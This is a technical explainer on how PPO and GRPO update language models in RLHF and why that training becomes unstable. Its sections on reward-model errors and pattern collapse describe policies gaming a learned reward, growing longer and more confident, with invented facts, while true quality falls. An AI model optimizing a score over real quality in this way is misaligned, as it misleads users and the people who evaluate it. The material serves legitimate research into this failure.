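# Proximal Policy Optimization in RLHF: how the samples used in each update affect training stability

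## How PPO turns sampled responses into an update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Engineers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can tell which of two answers is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and scores each response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The best-known RLHF systems use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

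PPO works in rounds. The language model writes a batch of responses, the training program scores each one, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters. The program then discards the responses, and the updated model writes new ones. Because the model produces its own training data, a bad round also damages the data for the next round, which is why the choice of samples matters so much for stability.

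In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. It defines a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A response is one complete text that the policy writes for a prompt, also called a rollout, completion, episode or trajectory.

### The three stages of RLHF

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model already trained to predict text trains further on answers that people wrote. In the second, people compare responses to the same prompt, and the reward model is trained on their choices. In the third, PPO trains the policy using the reward model's scores in place of human judgments.

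The usual assumption behind the reward model is that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$,

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $\phi$ its parameters. A gap of 1 between the scores means a 73 percent chance of winning. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary and someone has to fix it.

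Three OpenAI papers established the approach. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize. After the model was tuned on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86 percent of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones in 61 percent of comparisons, against 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used the same approach to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. Labelers preferred the output of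 its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Reproducing this work outside OpenAI was hard, partly because small implementation details affect whether training succeeds. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced it for the Reddit task with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and they published their code and settings. Their setup is the running example here.

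### Sampling a response and scoring it

The policy receives a Reddit post and writes a summary one token at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one according to those probabilities. Huang and colleagues draw up to 53 tokens at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability toward the tokens that were already likely. The program stores each token with the probability it had when drawn. PPO later uses these stored probabilities to measure how far the policy has moved.

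The reward model then takes the post and the summary as input and outputs a single number. It was trained to score only complete texts, so its score is meaningful only at the end-of-text token. If a summary lacks that token, the program assigns a fixed score of −1 instead, which also discourages the policy from writing summaries that don't end.

Pursuing this score alone would go wrong, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement and the policy can find texts that it overrates. RLHF therefore keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charges the policy for departing from it. The full reward for response $y$ is

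$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability of writing $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price. Averaged over many responses, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give it two purposes. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to the sort of text on which the reward model trained. Huang and colleagues follow them in setting $\beta$ to 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues instead let $\beta$ vary in some runs, moving it by at most 2 percent at a time to hold the divergence near a target.

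The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum and the program can charge each token separately. Write $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $s_t$ for the prompt plus all tokens before it, and $T$ for the last position. Then

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \quad \text{for } t < T,$$

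and the last token receives the same penalty plus the reward model's score. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it wrote the response.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) works through a three-token example in which the prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would". The reference model gives the three response tokens log probabilities of −3.321, −4.998 and −3.869, and the policy gives −3.653, −5.041 and −3.234. The differences are −0.332, −0.043 and +0.635. With $\beta$ at 0.05 and a score of 0.4 added at the last token, the rewards are +0.017, +0.002 and +0.368. (These figures include the minus sign before $\beta$ that the blog post's printed formula leaves out.) The first two tokens earn a small bonus because the policy finds them less likely than the reference model does. The penalty can be negative for single tokens like these,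 although the expected penalty under the policy cannot be.

### The critic and the advantage

A reward of 0.368 on the last token does not show which token deserves the credit, or whether 0.368 is good for this prompt. PPO handles both problems with another model, the critic. At every position, the critic predicts $V(s_t)$, the sum of the rewards still to come. Stiennon and colleagues give the critic its own parameters because, if it shared them with the policy, updating the critic could partly destroy the policy early in training. They initialize the critic as a copy of the reward model, as do Huang and colleagues.

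A token turned out better than expected if the reward it brought, plus the critic's new prediction, exceeds the old prediction. The difference is the temporal-difference residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, but the summarization work sets it to 1, so later rewards keep their full weight. $V$ is zero after the last token.

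The residual credits a token only with what the critic noticed at once. If the critic was slow to see that an opening phrase was good, the evidence turns up in later residuals. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, therefore add up the later residuals with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

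The result $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, which measures how much better the token did than expected. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the immediate residual, so it has little noise but a systematic error wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total reward from position $t$ onward minus $V(s_t)$. This removes the systematic error but adds all the noise from sampling the later tokens.

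To continue the example, in which $\lambda$ is 0.95, suppose the critic predicts 0.20 before the comma, 0.30 before "he" and 0.30 before "would". The program works backward from the last token.

| Token | Reward $r_t$ | Critic $V(s_t)$ | Residual $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | 0.017 | 0.20 | 0.117 | 0.180 |
| he | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.067 |
| would | 0.368 | 0.30 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

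With a value of 0.95, the weights shrink quickly. In a 53-token summary, the final residual reaches the first token with a weight of $0.95^{52}$, or about 7 percent. The final score therefore affects the updates for early tokens mostly through the critic's predictions at each token, and a poor critic misdirects those updates.

Before using the advantages from a group of responses, the program subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, a step that implementers call whitening. This makes a token's advantage depend on the other responses in the group, so an average summary counts as bad among excellent ones. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, computes the mean and standard deviation over all the responses in a PPO step because using small groups made training unstable.

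### The clipped objective

The policy can now learn: raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower the rest. The difficulty is how far to go. The advantages describe the policy that wrote the responses, and they lose their validity as the parameters change. PPO tracks the change with a probability ratio for each token,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

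where $\theta$ stands for the policy's current parameters. The denominator is the stored probability from the time of sampling. PPO then maximizes the average, over all tokens, of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. Schulman and colleagues chose this form to remove the incentive to push the ratio outside those limits.

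With a clip range $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy generated it, and earlier gradient steps have raised this to 0.26, the ratio is 1.3.

If the advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. A small change in the token's probability doesn't change this minimum, so the gradient is zero and the token doesn't contribute to the step. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.3. This minimum still depends on the ratio, and its gradient with respect to the token's probability is −1/0.20, or −5. The gradient therefore pushes down the probability of a token that had become more likely even though it was a bad choice.

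Now let the probability have fallen to 0.14, a ratio of 0.7. The cases swap.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | pushed down |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | pushed up |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

Clipping does not strictly limit a token's ratio. It removes the token's gradient but does not pull the ratio back, and because all tokens share the same parameters, the gradients of other tokens can push the ratio further out. Hugging Face measured ratios beyond the clip range of 0.2 in OpenAI's released 2019 code, which runs PPO against a learned reward model and supports only a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. After two epochs, the largest ratio was 1.23. When Hugging Face switched to PyTorch's version of the same optimizer, Adam, the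 largest ratio was 1.81, the smallest was 0.40, and the clip fraction (the share of tokens to which clipping applies) rose from 0.5 to 2 percent. Clipping also does not cap the objective for a token with a negative advantage and a large ratio. For example, a ratio of 10 and an advantage of −1 give a term of −10.

The clipping range of 0.2 comes from experiments on simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues tested several ranges on seven tasks, using policies with two 64-unit layers, and scored each setting from 0 for random behavior to 1 for the best result. A range of 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. Without clipping, the score was −0.39, worse than random behavior. These results are good evidence for limiting policy changes when reusing data, but they provide little evidence about the best range for a language model with billions of parameters. InstructGPT and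 the running example both keep 0.2.

On the first gradient step after sampling, clipping does nothing at all. The parameters have not changed yet, so the current and stored probabilities agree and every ratio is exactly 1. The gradient of $\rho_t \hat A_t$ is $\rho_t \hat A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, and with $\rho_t = 1$ this becomes

$$\hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),$$

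the ordinary policy gradient, which is much older than PPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses this fact to drop the minimum and the clipping from its analysis: with one gradient step per batch, they have no role. The argument assumes that the program computes the same probability twice. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it would move the ratios away from 1 before any learning had taken place.

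The optimizer changes the parameters slightly in the direction of the gradient. In parallel, the critic trains to reduce the squared error of its predictions. The program can then move on to new responses or repeat the step on the same ones, with ratios that are no longer 1.

### Counting updates and gradient steps

Huang and colleagues used these settings for the PPO stage. An epoch here is one full pass over a batch of responses, and a minibatch is the part of the batch used in one gradient step.

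| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Responses per batch | 512 |
| Minibatches per batch | 1 |
| Epochs per batch | 4 |
| Responses in the whole run | 1,000,000 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.05 |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 1.0 |
| Advantage parameter $\lambda$ | 0.95 |
| Clip range $\varepsilon$ (policy and critic) | 0.2 |
| Weight of the critic's loss | 0.1 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003, with a linear schedule |

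A million responses make about 1,953 batches of 512. PPO takes four gradient steps on each batch, or about 7,812 in all. The ratios are 1 on the first step for each batch, so clipping can act only on the other three. The dataset contains 116,722 posts, so the policy summarizes each post eight or nine times, generating a new summary each time.

From here on, an update means everything the program does with one batch of responses, however many gradient steps that takes. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a study of PPO on mathematical reasoning, has a convenient term for the number of steps within it, inner updates:

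$$\text{inner updates} = \frac{\text{batch size}}{\text{minibatch size}} \times \text{epochs}.$$

Papers seldom report this number, and the batch size alone doesn't determine it. It varies across five RLHF setups that all use 512 responses per batch, the fifth of which comes from *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023). The totals can be calculated from the published settings.

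| Setup | Minibatches × epochs | Inner updates | Updates in the run | Gradient steps in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summarization | 1 × 4 | 4 | about 3,900 | about 15,600 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 8 × 1 | 8 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1 × 4 | 4 | about 1,950 | about 7,800 |
| *AlpacaFarm* | 2 × 2 | 4 | 390 | 1,560 |
| *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* | 16 × 4 | 64 | about 156 | 10,000 |

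InstructGPT uses each response once and the running example uses each one four times, but InstructGPT takes more gradient steps between rounds of sampling. By its eighth minibatch, the policy has been updated seven times, so even in a single epoch, responses that are new to the optimizer can come from an older policy.

Inconsistent terminology makes comparisons between papers harder. *AlpacaFarm* uses "batch" both for the 512 responses it collects and for the 256 in a gradient step, and its "PPO step" contains several gradient steps. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) distinguishes three sizes: the number of prompts it samples for, the minibatch that fits into memory, and the larger group whose gradients it adds up before changing the parameters. Other authors call the piece that fits into memory a micro-batch; its size affects speed and hardware requirements but in principle has no effect on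 learning. Huang and colleagues use "epoch" both for a pass over the batch and for a pass over all the posts. In *DeepSeekMath*, a "single update" is a single gradient step. It also gives a training batch size of 1,024 with 64 responses per question, which could mean 1,024 responses to 16 questions or 65,536 responses to 1,024 questions.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

The critic is expensive, since it is often as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only score arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* removes it. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and compares each with the group:

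$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the group's scores and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage. The ratio and clipping are the same as in PPO, but the KL penalty moves from the reward to the objective. Because the group replaces the critic in estimating advantages, practitioners often sample far more responses per prompt than with PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

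GRPO is often used with verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem, rather than from a reward model. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight responses are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct, or none, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update apart from the KL term, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

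GRPO is usually paired with verifiable rewards, but it doesn't require them. DeepSeekMath trained its 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a learned reward model, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses GRPO for general alignment with human preferences. Still, much of the recent evidence on stability comes from verifiable tasks, including *Unlocking the Critic* and *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), which examines how training runs collapse. These experiments are easier to set up because there is no reward model to train, and easier to interpret because a rising score means more correct answers. Findings about ratios, clipping and old data should carry over to RLHF fairly well, since RLHF uses the same machinery. Findings about the reward need more care, because a reward model gives graded scores that rarely tie. Groups with no signal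 are therefore much less common, but a policy can learn to raise its scores without getting better.

### Five choices about the samples

Nothing in PPO's formulas fixes which samples go into them. Whoever sets up a run has to decide:

1. which prompts the policy answers, and how hard they are for it;
2. how many responses to collect before changing the policy, and how to divide them between more prompts and more attempts at each;
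3. which of the responses to keep, and how much weight each one gets;
4. how many gradient steps to take on a batch before discarding it;
5. how old a response may be, which becomes a separate question once sampling and training run at the same time or the program stores responses for later use.

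## What unstable RLHF training looks like and what causes it

Engineers use "unstable" to describe three different problems in RLHF training. First, the optimization can break down: entropy or gradients go out of control and the reward collapses. Second, the optimization can work as designed, so the reward climbs, but people like the responses less and less. Third, the same settings can succeed with one random seed and fail with another.

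### Three problems under one name

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* defines a run as collapsing at a given step if the reward drops below half its value within the next 50 gradient steps and stays there for at least 10. By this definition, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B collapsed between about step 160 and step 600. Both were trained on verifiable rewards with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in configurations picked because they were prone to collapse.

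When response quality falls while the reward rises, the problem is much easier to miss because the reward curve looks good throughout. Detecting it requires judging the responses by a standard that the training doesn't use, such as human ratings or a separate judge model.

Detecting variation between seeds requires several runs. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with PPO on programming problems with graded, verifiable scores. They ran their strongest baseline three times with different initializations of the critic. Two of the runs collapsed, so a single run could easily have made the baseline look stable. None of the three runs with their own method collapsed. This is encouraging but weak evidence that their method is more stable, because if both methods were equally prone to collapse, two failures in six runs would both fall on the baseline one time in five.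 Their main comparison between methods, like many in this field, uses one run per method and task.

### Errors in the reward model

PPO trains a policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this training continues. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so the study used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on most of those labels. PPO then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, with no KL penalty. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

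Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The gold score then followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. The formula fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gold score of $\beta d^*$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The peak comes at a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a score of 1.36. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead, the peak moves out to a divergence of about 20 and the score rises to 1.79. Changing the size of the proxy had this kind of effect. $\alpha$ stayed about the same across sizes, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could go further before quality fell.

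Random errors alone would not produce the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then true quality still rises with the score, on average by half as much. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be involved. A likely cause is that the reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data, and the policy moves toward such text as it trains.

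More human comparisons help, but slowly. In the same experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. In their model the gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

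where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Allowing more divergence than $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Those experiments did not use PPO. They picked the best of several responses or reweighted the policy's probabilities directly, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses up far more divergence than picking the best response does for the same improvement. The slow growth with data probably carries over to PPO, but the number of nats does not.

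### Pattern collapse behind a healthy loss

The gold reward model showed over-optimization in those experiments, but an ordinary run has no such model. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for signs of over-optimization in quantities that any training program can record. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with PPO against a learned reward model, using 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. Each update used 128 responses in minibatches of 32.

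With plain PPO the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose. Human raters and GPT-4 did not find the responses correspondingly better. The policy had settled on a few patterns that the reward model overrated, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. Three other curves gave it away:

- responses grew longer;
- the KL divergence from the reference model rose;
- perplexity fell, which means that the policy became more certain of the tokens it was writing.

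The reward model's mistakes may explain why responses grew longer. Zheng and colleagues inspected the Chinese comparisons where its scores differed most from human judgments, and found that the response it scored higher was notably longer and often contained invented facts. In English, it gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information. Training a policy to maximize such scores encourages long, confident answers.

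They then tested common remedies one by one.

| Remedy | Result in the 7B experiments |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | training took the same course as without it |
| Normalizing and clipping rewards | steadier for a time, but length and KL kept drifting |
| Normalizing and clipping advantages | similar effect, harder to tune |
| KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 | stable in long runs |
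| Bonus for high entropy | stable in long runs, but very sensitive to its settings |
| Training the critic before PPO starts | steadier early training |

Only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus kept long runs stable, and Zheng and colleagues recommend the KL penalty because the entropy bonus showed no clear advantage and was easier to get wrong. Both methods restrain the policy directly, whereas clipping a reward only limits how much one response can change the policy. Small changes in the wrong direction still add up over thousands of steps.

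Their final recipe, PPO-max, normalizes and clips rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards, then adds the KL penalty. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model and trains alone before PPO begins. The recipe also clips the critic's loss and the overall size of the gradient, keeps only a small store of experience, and mixes ordinary pretraining text into the policy's training. PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts about harmlessness, raters preferred its model in 62 percent of comparisons and the supervised model in 5 percent; on helpfulness, the figures were 44 and 30 percent. The full recipe is well supported, but the tests of single remedies used a subset of the data and stopped before training had finished, so they are better evidence of stability than of final quality.

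### How much the KL penalty can do

Zheng and colleagues call the KL penalty critical to stability, but they report that Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF used a weight of 0.001 and found no significant effect. The two results hardly conflict, because Zheng and colleagues used a weight of 0.05, which is 50 times as large. When a policy has moved 20 nats from the reference model, the penalty subtracts a full point of reward at a weight of 0.05 but only 0.02 points at 0.001, which is too little to offset the reward model's score. A one-point gap in reward raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50 percent to 73 percent, while a gap of 0.02 points raises it to only 50.5 percent.

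Even a strong KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits how far the policy drifts but doesn't improve its responses at a given distance.

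The 1-billion-parameter runs of Huang and colleagues show that a KL penalty weight of 0.05 can also be too small. In two of the four runs, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, which at that weight subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points per summary from the reward. Both runs still achieved a higher total reward than the others, so their reward model scores must have more than offset the penalty. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time, compared with nearly 80 percent for the best 6.9B model. Some of the failed summaries ran their words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

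The 1B reward model was weak. It picked the human-preferred summary in 62.8 percent of validation comparisons, compared with 68.9 percent for the 6.9B reward model. It agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed 73 and 77 percent of the time. The low win rate may therefore partly reflect disagreement between two automatic judges, though that doesn't explain the text without spaces. The weak reward model made the failure possible, but all four seeds used the same settings, so the difference between runs that failed and runs that didn't came from chance.

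### One score for hundreds of tokens

The reward model gives a single score to a response of several hundred tokens. Suppose a summary scores well because of one good sentence. Without a good critic, PPO raises the probability of every token in the summary, including those that didn't improve the score. Over many responses, the updates to irrelevant tokens cancel out, because the same tokens also appear in responses that score badly. In a single batch they cancel only partly, which leaves noise in the gradient. Longer responses contain more irrelevant tokens and so add more noise.

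Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that giving each token its own reward, an obvious remedy for instability, can make it worse. The reward model learns from people's judgments of whole responses, or at most of the claims and sentences in them. Those judgments don't contain the information needed to divide the reward model's score among single tokens, so the split mostly reflects quirks of the model. The policy is then trained on token rewards that look precise but are mostly noise.

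Their method scores individual sentences, an intermediate level between tokens and the whole response. It replaces each sentence with several variants, measures how much the reward model's score changes, and uses the changes to divide the score among the sentences. A small network then distributes each sentence's share over its tokens, within fixed limits. They report steadier PPO training on preference rewards, with responses of similar quality. The method requires many extra calls to the reward model, and that model's errors still affect the sentence scores.

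### A critic that starts wrong or stays wrong

Standard PPO relies on the critic to assign credit, so a bad critic pushes the policy in the wrong direction even when the rewards are perfect. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, which studied mathematics problems whose answers are checked by a program, so the policy had no reward model to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5 32B with PPO to reason at length before answering. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

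They traced the problem to the common practice of initializing the critic from a reward model. Because a reward model is trained only on complete texts, it tends to give incomplete ones low scores. Huang and colleagues saw this in their summarization models, where the scores before the final token were almost always negative. Used as a critic, such a model predicts a low value at the start of a response and higher values toward the end, regardless of what the response says, so each token appears to have raised the expected reward.

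Suppose the predicted value climbs by 0.01 per token and $\lambda$ is 0.95. A token far from the end collects an advantage of

$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.01}{1-0.95} = 0.2,$$

and it collects almost the same amount if the final answer is wrong. Tokens close to the end collect less of this undeserved credit. Yuan and colleagues measured this bias toward early tokens and concluded that it pushed the policy to stop sooner.

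The same value of $\lambda$ also weakens the critic's training. For a token 1,000 tokens before the end, the final reward's weight in the critic's target shrinks to $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, so the critic learns almost nothing directly from the outcome and trains on its own later predictions.

Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic on responses from a fixed policy and set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets and to a lower value for the policy's advantages. They compared the results on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a context limit of 8,000 tokens.

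| Method | AIME accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and separate $\lambda$ values | 41.9 |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8 |

With the pretrained critic, the responses no longer collapsed in length, which supports the explanation. But Zheng and colleagues found that starting the critic from the reward model or from the supervised model made little difference in the end. Response length probably explains the disagreement. Their chat responses were much shorter than a long mathematical argument, so the real score reached more of the tokens and training could correct the critic before its errors did much damage.

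Newer work shows how far off a critic can be. The usual measure is explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\text{return} - V)}{\text{Var}(\text{return})},$$

where the return is the total reward that actually followed. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is what a constant guess would achieve. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, reports a value of −39 in exploratory PPO runs with 27 billion parameters. The critic's errors there had 40 times the variance of the returns themselves. Raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's brought the value to +0.11. In *Unlocking the Critic*, a new critic's average prediction began at −5.5 and took about 20 steps to reach the average return. Its individual predictions went on improving long after that, so a critic with the right average may still be a poor guide to single responses.

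Explained variance can also mislead. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so any sound method should have scored almost perfectly. Ordinary PPO collapsed even with $\lambda$ at 1, where the critic has the least influence. Replacing PPO's clipping with a rule that limits the absolute change in a token's probability made training stable. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99, which lets more of the critic's errors into the advantages, made it unstable again. The critic was predicting values outside the range from 0 to 1, although every reward was 0 or 1, and restricting its output to that range restored stability. Explained variance had climbed close to 1 in an unstable run because the targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions. Measuring it against the actual outcomes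 avoids this problem.

Evidence suggests that a critic with a systematic error can ruin a run, but that making an adequate critic more accurate helps little. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared two critics in PPO training on mathematics, one of which received information that the policy did not have. At the last token, the better-informed critic explained 97 percent of the variance and the other explained 53 percent, yet the accuracy of the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size from 16 to 4,096. The two critics were almost equally good near the start of a response, so the extra information mainly helped where few tokens remained.

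### Entropy that falls or grows

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At one position it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and training programs usually report the average over all positions. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06.

Some decline in entropy is normal, since a policy that learns which answers are good should become more certain. Entropy collapse is an excessive decline. PPO makes successful tokens more likely, so the policy tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes, and the next update reinforces the old ones again. *What Broke & Why* (2026) shows this in a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. By then it had largely stopped exploring. In a choice between two tokens, that drop in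 entropy is roughly equivalent to going from 95-to-5 odds to 99-to-1.

*Long-MDR* (2026), which studies agents that carry out long research tasks, distinguishes collapse from healthy convergence by whether entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. Its collapsed policies still wrote long responses and used their tools, but they repeated nearly the same searches, so a normal response length does not rule out collapse. The falling perplexity in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues is a related sign, since it also reflects growing certainty. But the reward was still rising in those experiments, so a test that requires a reward plateau would not have detected the problem.

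Entropy can also run away upward. The policy then spreads its probability over tokens that make no sense in context, and the text falls apart. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* estimates how each token's update changes entropy. The result depends on the advantage and on how likely the token already was. For a policy that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its formula produces these values, leaving out the learning rate:

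| Token that the policy wrote | Advantage | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| likely (0.9) | +1 | −0.04 |
| likely (0.9) | −1 | +0.04 |
| unlikely (0.1) | +1 | +0.36 |
| unlikely (0.1) | −1 | −0.36 |

Rewarding a rare token or punishing a common one flattens the policy's distribution, and the reverse sharpens it. If the policy chooses between two tokens and samples one nine times as often as the other, these effects cancel on average when both have the same advantage, because the common token's updates are smaller but more frequent. Entropy drifts when advantages are correlated with probabilities, for instance when the rewarded tokens are mostly ones the policy already favored.

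In all four combinations of model and dataset, entropy rose sharply when reward collapsed. Blocking the updates with the largest predicted increases in entropy kept every run stable to the end. Also blocking those with the largest predicted decreases made the runs collapse sooner than with no blocking. Gemma3-4B on one mathematics dataset collapsed at about step 500 with no blocking, stayed stable when only the increases were blocked, and collapsed at about step 250 when both were blocked. The benefit therefore can't come from smaller updates in general, since the run that blocked both discarded the most. This is good evidence that rising entropy helps cause the collapse, though something else may start the rise.

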